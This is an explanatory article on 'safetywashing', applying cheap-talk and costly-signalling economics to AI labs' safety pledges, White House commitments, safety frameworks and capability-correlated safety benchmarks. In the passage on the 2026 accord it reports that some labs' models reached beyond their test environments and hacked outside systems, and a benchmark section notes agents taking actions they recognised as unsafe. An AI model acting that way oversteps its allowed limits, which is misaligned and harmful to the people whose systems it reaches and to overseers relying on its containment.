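# Safetywashing and the charge that AI labs' safety claims are cheap talk

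## What safetywashing means and when a promise is cheap talk

Safetywashing is the practice of presenting an AI company, a project or a research result as better for AI safety than it is. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", the environmentalists' term for companies making themselves or their products look cleaner than they are. The term is part of a wider dispute about AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Labs publish pledges, test results and policies on dangerous capabilities. Critics argue that labs lose nothing by making many of these statements or going back on them, so outsiders can learn little from them about how careful a lab is. Defenders answer that reputation, law and real sacrifice can make a pledge binding.

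In *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong dated 1 July 2022, Adam Scholl proposed the word for something Scholl expected to spread as AI safety attracted money and attention. The post opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. Scholl wrote that Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. The post then turns to hotel signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed. Scholl grants that greenwashing often does some good and guesses that the signs have a mildly positive effect. Scholl also allows that some hotels earnestly care, but suspects they would care less if water and power were cheaper.

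Scholl's one AI example is an unnamed start-up that planned to train models to use every API in the world (the interfaces programs use to communicate with each other) and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The description fits Adept, whose *Announcing our Series B* page dates the firm's introduction to April 2022. In *A human centric path to AGI*, Greylock, one of Adept's investors, promised a system trained on "every software tool and API out there", but called the path "tractable" rather than "safest".

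Scholl hedged both stories in footnotes. The Chevron figures came from a book hostile to the company, and Scholl "wouldn't be stunned" if they were misleading, though the preserve and the advertisements do exist. Scholl knew the start-up only from the text on its website, had not spoken to anyone there, and guessed that the project would do harm. The word was not quite new, since a commenter under Scholl's post recalled hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018. Those circles also used "ethics-washing", which *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) applies to cases where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) later applied Scholl's word to the benchmarks researchers use to measure safety.

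The analogy with greenwashing is weak in one respect, because no one can measure how safe a lab is, which makes it hard to show that the lab has misrepresented its safety. A reply to *Beware safety washing*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that marketing oneself as safe will always be cheaper than being safe, but points out that anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety.

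Scholl's charge is misleading portrayal. Saying that a claim costs nothing to make is a separate charge, and either can hold without the other. Chevron's advertisements were expensive, and a lab's one-line promise to test its models may be free and true. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when a listener can learn something from an interested party's claims.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement or promise that a speaker can make without giving anything up and without being penalized if it turns out to be false or is broken. In *Cheap Talk*, a survey for non-specialists, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that such statements are not always worthless, because listeners act on what they hear. If a misled listener would do something that also hurts the speaker, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth.

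In their example, a worker, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low. An employer, Rayco, does not know and can give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. In the first version, the demanding job suits Sally only if her ability is high. She tells Rayco the truth, and Rayco can believe her, because a lie would get her the wrong job. In the second version, the demanding job pays better and Rayco can hardly monitor her work, so she wants it whatever her ability. She claims high ability in either case, and Rayco learns nothing by asking. A lab that describes its own carefulness is usually closer to the second Sally, because it gains when customers, recruits and regulators think it is careful, whether or not it is.

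*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case where the speaker wants the listener to believe something slightly better than the truth. Precise claims fail because the listener would discount them and the speaker would exaggerate to compensate, but vague claims can still be credible. Suppose a lab knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, a regulator thinks every value equally likely, and the lab wants the regulator's estimate to be 0.1 too high. The lab can credibly send one of two messages, "below 0.3", which the regulator takes as 0.15 on average, or "above 0.3", which the regulator takes as 0.65. If the model's safety is 0.2, the lab wants the regulator to estimate 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, the lab truthfully says "below 0.3". In this simple version of the model, no message conveys any information once the lab wants to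 exaggerate by 0.25 or more. More generally, talk can convey more information when the two sides' preferences are closer.

A pledge is a statement about what the lab intends to do, and Farrell and Rabin set two tests for such statements. The speaker should want the listener to believe the statement only if it is true, and being believed should give the speaker a reason to carry it out. If two friends want to dine together and one says "I'm off to Eatery 2", the statement passes both tests. A promise to a business partner to work hard fails both if each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does. A careless lab's safety pledge also fails both. The lab wants the regulator to believe the pledge whether or not it plans to keep it, and once the regulator is satisfied and turns its attention elsewhere, the lab has less reason than before to spend money on safety.

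Treating cheap talk as noise is always consistent with rational play. Farrell and Rabin think real people start from the literal meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" They add that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests, so a promise that is only cheap talk has some small value even from a stranger.

Reputation matters more. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) cites a line of research going back to 1985 on how track records and repeated dealings make talk credible. Strictly, such talk is no longer cheap, because speakers who break their word lose future trust. That could matter for labs, which are few, prominent and always making new promises. The effect depends on whether anyone notices a broken promise and acts on it. The record of voluntary commitments (public pledges that no law requires), such as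 those in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), is relevant here.

### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Michael Spence, 1973) considers applicants who lack such a reputation because they enter the market too rarely to build one. All of them would claim to be capable. In Spence's numerical example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, and it doesn't raise anyone's output. Suppose employers believe that applicants with at least 1.5 units are the more productive ones, so they pay them 2 and everyone else 1. Less productive workers would net 0.5 with that much education and 1 without it, so they don't get it. More productive workers net 1.25 with it and would net 1 without it, so they do. The employers' belief is therefore confirmed, as it would be with any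 threshold between 1 and 2.

All of this depends on an assumption Spence calls critical, that the signal costs more for those who lack the quality. If it costs everyone the same, everyone will invest in it equally and employers cannot tell them apart. A costly signal is therefore a statement or act whose cost a careless sender would be less willing to bear than a careful one. Chevron's advertisements cost millions but fail this test, because a dirty oil company can buy airtime at the same rate as a clean one.

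Suppose a lab makes a pledge, and being believed is worth 6 to any lab in staff, sales and goodwill. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) includes workers, governments, universities and think tanks in the system through which such signals travel. Keeping the pledge lowers a careful lab's payoff by 2, since it already takes most of the precautions, and a careless lab's payoff by 10. The careful lab keeps its word whether or not anybody checks.

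| | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no pledge | 0 | 0 |
| Pledges and keeps it | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Pledges and breaks it | (would not) | 6 − expected penalty |

With no penalty, the careless lab gains 6 by pledging and breaking its word, so both labs pledge. A listener who thought 30% of labs were careful should still think so after hearing a pledge, because every lab makes the same one. The pledge separates the labs only if the expected penalty exceeds 6. The expected penalty is the chance that someone catches and punishes a broken pledge, times the size of the punishment. If one broken pledge in four is punished, the punishment must exceed 24, and if only one in ten is, it must exceed 60. With a penalty that large, the careless lab doesn't pledge, and the listener can take a pledge as a sign of care. Real labs will not all gain 6 from being believed, so a penalty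 may deter only some careless ones. If it deterred half of them, the listener's estimate that a pledging lab is careful would rise from 30% to about 46%.

Making a pledge expensive can make things worse if every lab pays the same amount. For example, the penalty could be replaced with a fee of 5 for every lab that pledges, perhaps for an outside audit that has no consequences. Before the fee, the careful lab nets 4 from its pledge and the careless lab nets 6. With the fee, the careful lab would lose 1 by pledging, so it stops, but the careless lab still gains 1 and keeps pledging.

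Commenters on Scholl's post disagreed about the same point. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, recommended a questionnaire for authors who claim that their paper reduces the gravest risks from AI. Another commenter expected it to become box-ticking, because researchers with nothing to say about safety would have to write something. A colleague of Hendrycks replied that a specific written claim at least gives critics something to attack. The objection is in effect that the form takes everyone the same effort, while the reply is that it makes a false claim more likely to be caught, and both can be right.

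A lab can incur costs other than fines. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes four kinds of costly signal. It takes the scheme from the political scientist Kai Quek, whose *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) derives it by asking whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether that cost depends on the sender's later actions.

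- **Tying hands:** the lab pays later, and only if it breaks its word. A lab does this when it publishes a safety framework, its policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, before an audience that would punish a departure from it.
- **Sunk costs:** the lab pays at once, whatever it does afterwards. Money for a large model-testing facility is an example.
- **Installment costs:** the lab pays later, again whatever it does. Lost revenue from holding back a model comes close, and CSET puts Anthropic's delay of its first Claude model here.
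- **Reducible costs:** the lab pays at once and recovers some of the outlay through its later conduct. CSET's example is investment in models whose workings people can interpret. A deposit that an outside body returns once the lab has kept its pledge would be a purer case, and Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss escrow of this sort for governments.

A more recent case shows that the third kind is less clear-cut in practice. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, but kept the model from the public because of its skill at cyberattack. Such restraint is expensive. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), argues that a model earns back its cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay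 shortens that period. But selected partners did get access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic could end this cost at any time by releasing the model. Quek notes that installments the sender can stop may need to be combined with some tying of hands.

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds raised credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. Those experiments measured what observers believed, and observers can be fooled, so the results don't show how well the four kinds separate careful labs from careless ones. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive state will always copy sunk and installment costs, because it gains even more from being trusted than a restrained state does. The audit fee in the example attracts the wrong lab for the same reason.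 An outsider must also guess what a signal cost the lab, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that commercial actors "may conceptualize the costs differently from governments".

Tied hands and reducible costs work better because they make breaking a promise worse for whoever made it than keeping it, but the penalty has to grow with the benefit of being believed. If progress in AI raised that benefit from 6 to 60, a punishment that falls on one breach in four would have to exceed 240. A second problem, raised by Patell and Guest, is that the people who made a promise may change their aims or lose their positions before they have to keep it. Patell and Guest write about states, which have far more to gain, but labs also change leaders and expect their stakes to grow.

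### Skin in the game

People have skin in the game when they bear a share of the harm if their own decisions turn out badly. Nassim Taleb used the phrase as the title of his book *Skin in the Game: Hidden Asymmetries in Daily Life*, which The Economist covered in *Nassim Taleb explains the power of “skin in the game”* (2018). The asymmetry is that one party keeps the gains from a risk while another takes the losses.

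Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* that anyone whose actions might harm others must also risk suffering some damage. They admire Hammurabi's code, which some 3,800 years ago prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner, though they accept money in place of execution. A builder knows more about the foundations than any inspector, so they believe only the builder's own exposure will prevent hidden shortcuts. They also argue that exposure works as a filter, because bad drivers eventually remove themselves from the road, whereas a forecaster who suffers nothing for mistakes can go on making them.

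Their mathematics covers the opposite case, an agent who takes a share of every gain, pays nothing towards losses, and must stop after the first loss. If each period goes well with probability F, the agent can expect about F/(1 − F) good periods, so expected pay is roughly the agent's share × the average gain × F/(1 − F), whatever the size of the loss. For example, a bet that wins 1 with 99% probability and loses 200 otherwise loses about 1 a round on average, yet an agent with a 10% share expects to collect 9.9 before the first loss. The same agent would expect only 0.9 from a sound bet that wins 1 with 90% probability and loses 1 otherwise. A lab whose model has a small chance of doing enormous damage to other people faces a similar temptation to take the risk, and several years without an accident would be poor evidence that it had resisted.

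Taleb and Sandis count a damaged reputation as skin in the game, as with a surgeon whose mistakes are visible, except where the gains are too large for reputation to matter or where the harm is hard to trace and the culprit can shift the blame. They also call skin in the game necessary but perhaps not sufficient, citing research on overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk as a result. This caveat is especially relevant to AI because a lab's own staff would be among the victims of the worst disasters that safety researchers fear, yet people who sincerely think the odds are low will run a risk that they share.

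A lab can pay for a signal while others still bear the harm from its models. In the worked example, a punishment above 24 stops the careless lab from pledging but does not make it careful. Keeping the pledge would cost the lab 10 and bring in 6, so it makes no promise and carries on as before. Outsiders can now tell the labs apart, but they bear the same harm. Suppose instead that the careless lab's conduct does 15 worth of harm on average, that precautions costing 10 would prevent this harm, and that the law makes the lab pay for all the harm it does, whether or not it has pledged. Precautions then cost the lab less than the harm would, so it has reason to take them even if no outsider ever learns that it did.

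## The critics' case on White House pledges

Critics apply the same reasoning to the promises that AI companies made to the White House under President Biden in 2023 and under President Trump in 2026. If a pledge is vague, nobody can show that a company has broken it. Even a clear breach may go unnoticed if nobody monitors the pledge, and a company that is caught loses nothing if there is no penalty. Any of these defects can bring the expected penalty close to zero, so careful and careless labs alike can sign with little risk, and outsiders can't use a signature to tell them apart.

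Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, who examined the 2023 pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that signing can do harm by giving the public the illusion that a company is taking serious action when it has changed nothing. Some people will believe the empty pledge and stop pressing for more.

### What the companies promised in 2023

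In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. The last column of the table shows how many yes-or-no items Wang and colleagues later divided each commitment into.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To have staff and outsiders probe models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | 3 |
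| Information sharing | To exchange information about risks with other companies and with governments | 4 |
| Weight security | To guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and disloyal staff | 3 |
| Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 |
| Content provenance | To watermark or label AI-made audio and images | 4 |
| Public reporting | To publish what models can and cannot do, and the results of safety tests | 7 |
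| Research on societal risks | To advance safety research and privacy, and to protect children | 4 |
| Society's challenges | To support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and public education about AI | 3 |

Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "a critical step". Apple joined in July 2024, and by then the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) was calling them "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". Nobody had yet published a thorough check of whether the companies were keeping the commitments.

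The July and September pledges both limited which models they covered. The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. On a strict reading, it would never apply to a lab that kept releasing models slightly weaker than the leader's. The September text closed most of that gap by comparing each new model with the company's own best one, but a company could still release a cheaper, slightly weaker model outside the pledge.

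The companies also said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* welcomed the commitments but warned that American legislation might take a long time, and called the text vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines. O'Brien and Miller, reporting on the July announcement, noted that some commitments called for third-party oversight without any detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

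Much of the list also described things the leading companies already did. OpenAI had brought in more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and the following month it began paying outsiders who reported security flaws. In 2021, Adobe and Microsoft had helped found the main industry coalition for labeling the origin of images. Publishing what a model can do is also good marketing. A promise to carry on as before may be true, and outsiders may learn something about current practice from it, but it gives a company no reason to become more careful.

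### What the scores measure

Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 items directly from the commitments and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if its own documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the item described. The researchers excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

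Two of the researchers scored every item independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording, and some to the uneven detail in the companies' documents. The disagreement is some of the best evidence for the critics' point about vagueness, because if two careful readers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores, a company accused of breaking its word would have plenty of room to argue.

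The average score was about 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Weight security had the lowest average of any commitment, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three items. Third-party reporting averaged 34%, and eight companies scored zero. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

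All 16 companies had made essentially the same promises, but their highest and lowest scores were 70 percentage points apart. An outsider could therefore infer little from a signature about how much evidence a company would later be able to show of keeping its promises. This fits the critics' argument, but the study did not include companies that never signed, and if those would have averaged 20%, a signature was informative after all.

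A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment, because only one of the eight, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reason to say little about how it protects its weights. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had documented each of the three security items, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. Some promises were also a poor fit for some signatories. Meta, one of the eleven companies with a zero, was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, and some other signatories mostly did not develop models.

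Silence is harder to excuse when a company has pledged to publish. OpenAI scored high overall but missed the points for reporting its flagship model's limitations and suitable uses, which it had committed to report publicly. That gap in the public record is close to a breach, unless OpenAI could show that the model fell outside the pledge or that the researchers had applied too strict a standard.

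Points can also mislead, because companies could earn them for having nothing to label. The commitment on watermarking and labeling had the highest average, 92%, but half of the 16 companies had no audio or image models, and many of their points came this way. Their scores on this commitment make up 32 of the 480 scores overall. Excluding them lowers the overall average only slightly, to about 50%, but affects individual companies more. A company with 11 points out of 30, four of them for watermarks it had no use for, would drop from 37% to 27%.

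All 16 companies also earned a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. Only seven earned the further point for a forum that actually shares information on risks. Meta earned its child-protection point by partnering with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct had the opposite effect.

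The timing of the evidence is a bigger problem for the charge of cheap talk. When the researchers used an AI search tool to find more documents, they asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signing, so a company could earn some points for work it had finished before making any pledge. Critics and defenders disagree about whether the pledges changed companies' conduct, but the study measures how much companies disclosed about that conduct.

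The study offers only hints on that question. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish documents before the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges suited the first group's existing business better. If so, the gap reflects which companies signed first rather than the effect of signing.

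Two steps may also reflect real change. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, in the same month they made the commitments. Its six members at the end of 2024 had the six highest scores. OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for risk assessments, and they were the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with government. Both steps match what the companies had promised, but they may also have had other causes. Governments were paying much more attention to AI by then, and 14 other companies made the same promise to share information with government without earning the point.

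The study's clearest examples of safetywashing are companies' claims to have kept their commitments. Meta claimed to have fulfilled the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models that anyone could read anyway. Salesforce claimed credit for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. The researchers gave neither company the point. Losing a point in an academic paper is a small penalty, and it came long after the companies had benefited from any goodwill their claims earned.

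### Safety frameworks

Many labs have since written more detailed promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed further voluntary commitments, and 12 companies went on to publish safety frameworks. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) scored those 12 documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere's lowest, with 8%, while the median was 18%.

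The scores are low partly because of the criteria used. Managing the risks of advanced AI is a young discipline, while aviation has had decades to learn from crashes. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the companies could have promised much more without inventing new practices.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that has promised only to consider a pause does not break that promise by going ahead, so a monitor would have no violation to report. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry without any company violating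 its own framework.

Some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. A lab may have good reasons to revise a promise as it learns more about a danger, but Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot easily tell such a revision from a retreat unless the lab publicly logs and explains its changes. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause is the best-known change of this kind. If a company can rewrite a promise shortly before it becomes burdensome, it never has to break it, so the expected penalty for breaking it hardly matters.

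The study covers what companies wrote, and a lab could be more or less careful in practice than its framework. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, looks at a wider range of practices in its AI Safety Index, which it updated in July 2026. Stelling and colleagues describe the index as covering 33 indicators in six areas. That breadth brings the index closer to measuring what companies do, but it gives less detail about their promises.

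### The accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name overstates the contents. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which Elon Musk's SpaceX owns. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the White House commitments of July 2023, did not sign the accord.

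Trump published the accord on his social network, Truth Social. It runs to two pages, one of which holds the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should establish:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
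- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

The companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into outside systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Outsiders are more likely to catch a failure here than under most of the 2023 commitments, because a hacked company may notice the intrusion and has good reason to complain.

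The accord creates no new legal requirements. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

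The pledges were given deadlines on 3 December 2026, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its controls. Each must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. A Reuters story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes a weaker promise that the companies "will aim" to convene the board committees by the same date to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

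This is still an improvement on 2023, when nobody could have said when a company had failed to "advance privacy". Anyone can check whether a company has announced a plan by New Year's Eve, and a company that has hired an auditor can name the firm. The order of the deadlines is odd, however, because the companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. If a company writes those standards itself, it can also pass its audit by setting them low, which is a practical form of Wheeler's objection.

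An auditor could greatly increase the expected penalty for breaking a pledge. In the earlier worked example, if one broken pledge in ten was punished, the punishment had to exceed 60 to deter a careless lab. If auditors raised the chance to three in four, anything above 8 would be enough. But the accord contains no punishment, so a lab loses nothing by being caught, and better detection does not help.

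An auditor's findings also have to reach someone willing to punish the company. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and nothing in the four layers gives the public or the government a right to see the findings. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor might have taken those warnings to the directors earlier, but customers and regulators would still have had to learn of them from a newspaper.

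Directors can dismiss executives, so they have the power to insist on repairs. If they did, the accord would cost careless labs more than careful ones, because careless labs would have more to repair. A signal needs this difference in cost to be useful. If boards merely file the reports, the audit is no better a signal than the flat fee in the earlier example.

The auditors could have the most effect when combined with existing law. State, federal and EU laws prohibit some false claims about safety, and a critical audit report in a company's files would make it harder for the company to claim it didn't know. The accord would supply only the evidence, and a regulator or court would have to obtain the report and act on it.

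## The critics' case on safety benchmarks

Nobody can measure a lab's safety the way they can measure a company's carbon emissions, so people can use the charge of safetywashing to attack those who hold different views. A researcher who finds extinction from AI far-fetched may work on making models less prejudiced and sincerely call this AI safety, while a colleague with other priorities may see it as safetywashing.

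A safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, meant to measure a property such as honesty, fairness or resistance to misuse. Labs publish these scores when they release models, and outsiders can often check them by running the test again. But in the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues argue that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. If so, a lab can report progress on safety whenever it builds a more capable model. Ren and colleagues tested models available in mid-2024, which are far weaker than today's.

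### Measuring the link with general ability

Ren and colleagues began with the scores of 26 chat models (models tuned for conversation) on 12 tests of ability, including mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They standardized each test's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with more widely spread scores would not dominate. They then found the first principal component, the weighted combination of the 12 tests that best captures how the models differ. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the standardized scores, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Each model's value on this component is its capabilities score, which ranged from −7.56 for the smallest model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

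The researchers then ran the models on each safety benchmark, counting higher scores as safer, and calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores. They call the result the capabilities correlation. It is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models have these ranks:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
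|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety benchmark X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Safety benchmark Y | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

With no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. For benchmark X, only D's and E's ranks differ, by one place each, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For benchmark Y, S is 4 + 9 + 4 + 0 + 9 = 26 and the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. A lab could expect to rise in the ranking on X just by building a more capable model, but not on Y.

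The paper gives correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%. For comparison, it cites a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. It treats anything below 40% as low. The researchers also estimated the computation used to train 21 of the models and correlated each benchmark's scores with it.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability | Correlation with training compute |
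|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% | 83% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% | 80% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 78% | 77% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting tricks meant to elicit harmful answers | −28% to −43% | −9% to −23% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behavior in text adventure games | −50% | −32% |
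| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −67% | −67% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81% to −88% | −83% to −91% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks in the study correlated closely with models' general ability. Ren and colleagues suggest that the correlation may be stronger for tests of moral knowledge, such as ETHICS, than for tests of behavior, such as MACHIAVELLI, though they warn against assuming this without measuring it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports a gap between knowledge and behavior on several benchmarks, where agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) recognized an action as unsafe and took it anyway.

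WMDP counts wrong answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as safe, so it resembles a general science exam with the marks reversed. Its scores have a −88% correlation with general ability, which is as strong a relationship as a correlation of 88%. The researchers think such tests are of little use for safetywashing because a lab can't raise its score by building a more capable model. But a lab with a weak model gets a good score without doing any safety work.

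*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in eight agents that operate phones. It tested them at moments when the next tap could do harm, such as by buying a subscription the user had not approved. The weakest agent, AutoGLM 9B, avoided the unsafe action 90.5% of the time but took the safe one only 19.0% of the time. In the remaining 71.5% of cases, it did nothing relevant. Across the eight agents, general skill correlated at 0.91 with doing anything relevant, but at only 0.24 with choosing safely among the relevant actions.

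### How ability gets into a safety score

Calibration shows how a safety score can end up measuring ability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. In a simplified form, it is the sum of two parts:

- **Calibration error:** the average of (confidence − accuracy)², where accuracy is how often the model is right at that level of confidence
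- **Refinement:** the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which shrinks towards zero as a model gets nearly everything right

Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration error is zero and its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so its Brier score is 0.24. A second model is always 99% confident and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration error is 0.09², or about 0.008, and its refinement term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its Brier score is about 0.098. The second model has a much lower, and therefore better, Brier score even though it is overconfident and the first is perfectly calibrated.

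Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the Brier score's calibration component, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The contrast is less clear on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, where the correlation for RMS calibration error was 47.9%, above the paper's own limit for a low correlation. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, but a lab that used it to compare a new model with an old one would mostly be reporting that the new model knew more.

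*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. R-Judge is a benchmark that asks models to label records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, whereas the share of safe records that a model correctly labeled safe correlated at only 0.16. F1 is also easy to game, since a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

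### Why a high score can be free

A lab that wants a more capable product will pay the high cost of training a larger model anyway. Any resulting gain on ETHICS or TruthfulQA comes at no extra cost, whether the lab is careful or careless, so outsiders can't use the scores to tell the two apart. The same is true of a pledge that carries no penalty for breaking it. If the score is accurate, the lab also hasn't broken a promise that outsiders could punish. But presenting the score as evidence of work on safety is misleading.

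Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing can happen. Research may pass as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Companies may report scores that rise with a model's general capabilities to look responsible, especially under pressure from the public or regulators. Researchers may describe capabilities work as safety work to win grants. Only the second directly concerns labs' public claims, and all three can happen without anyone lying.

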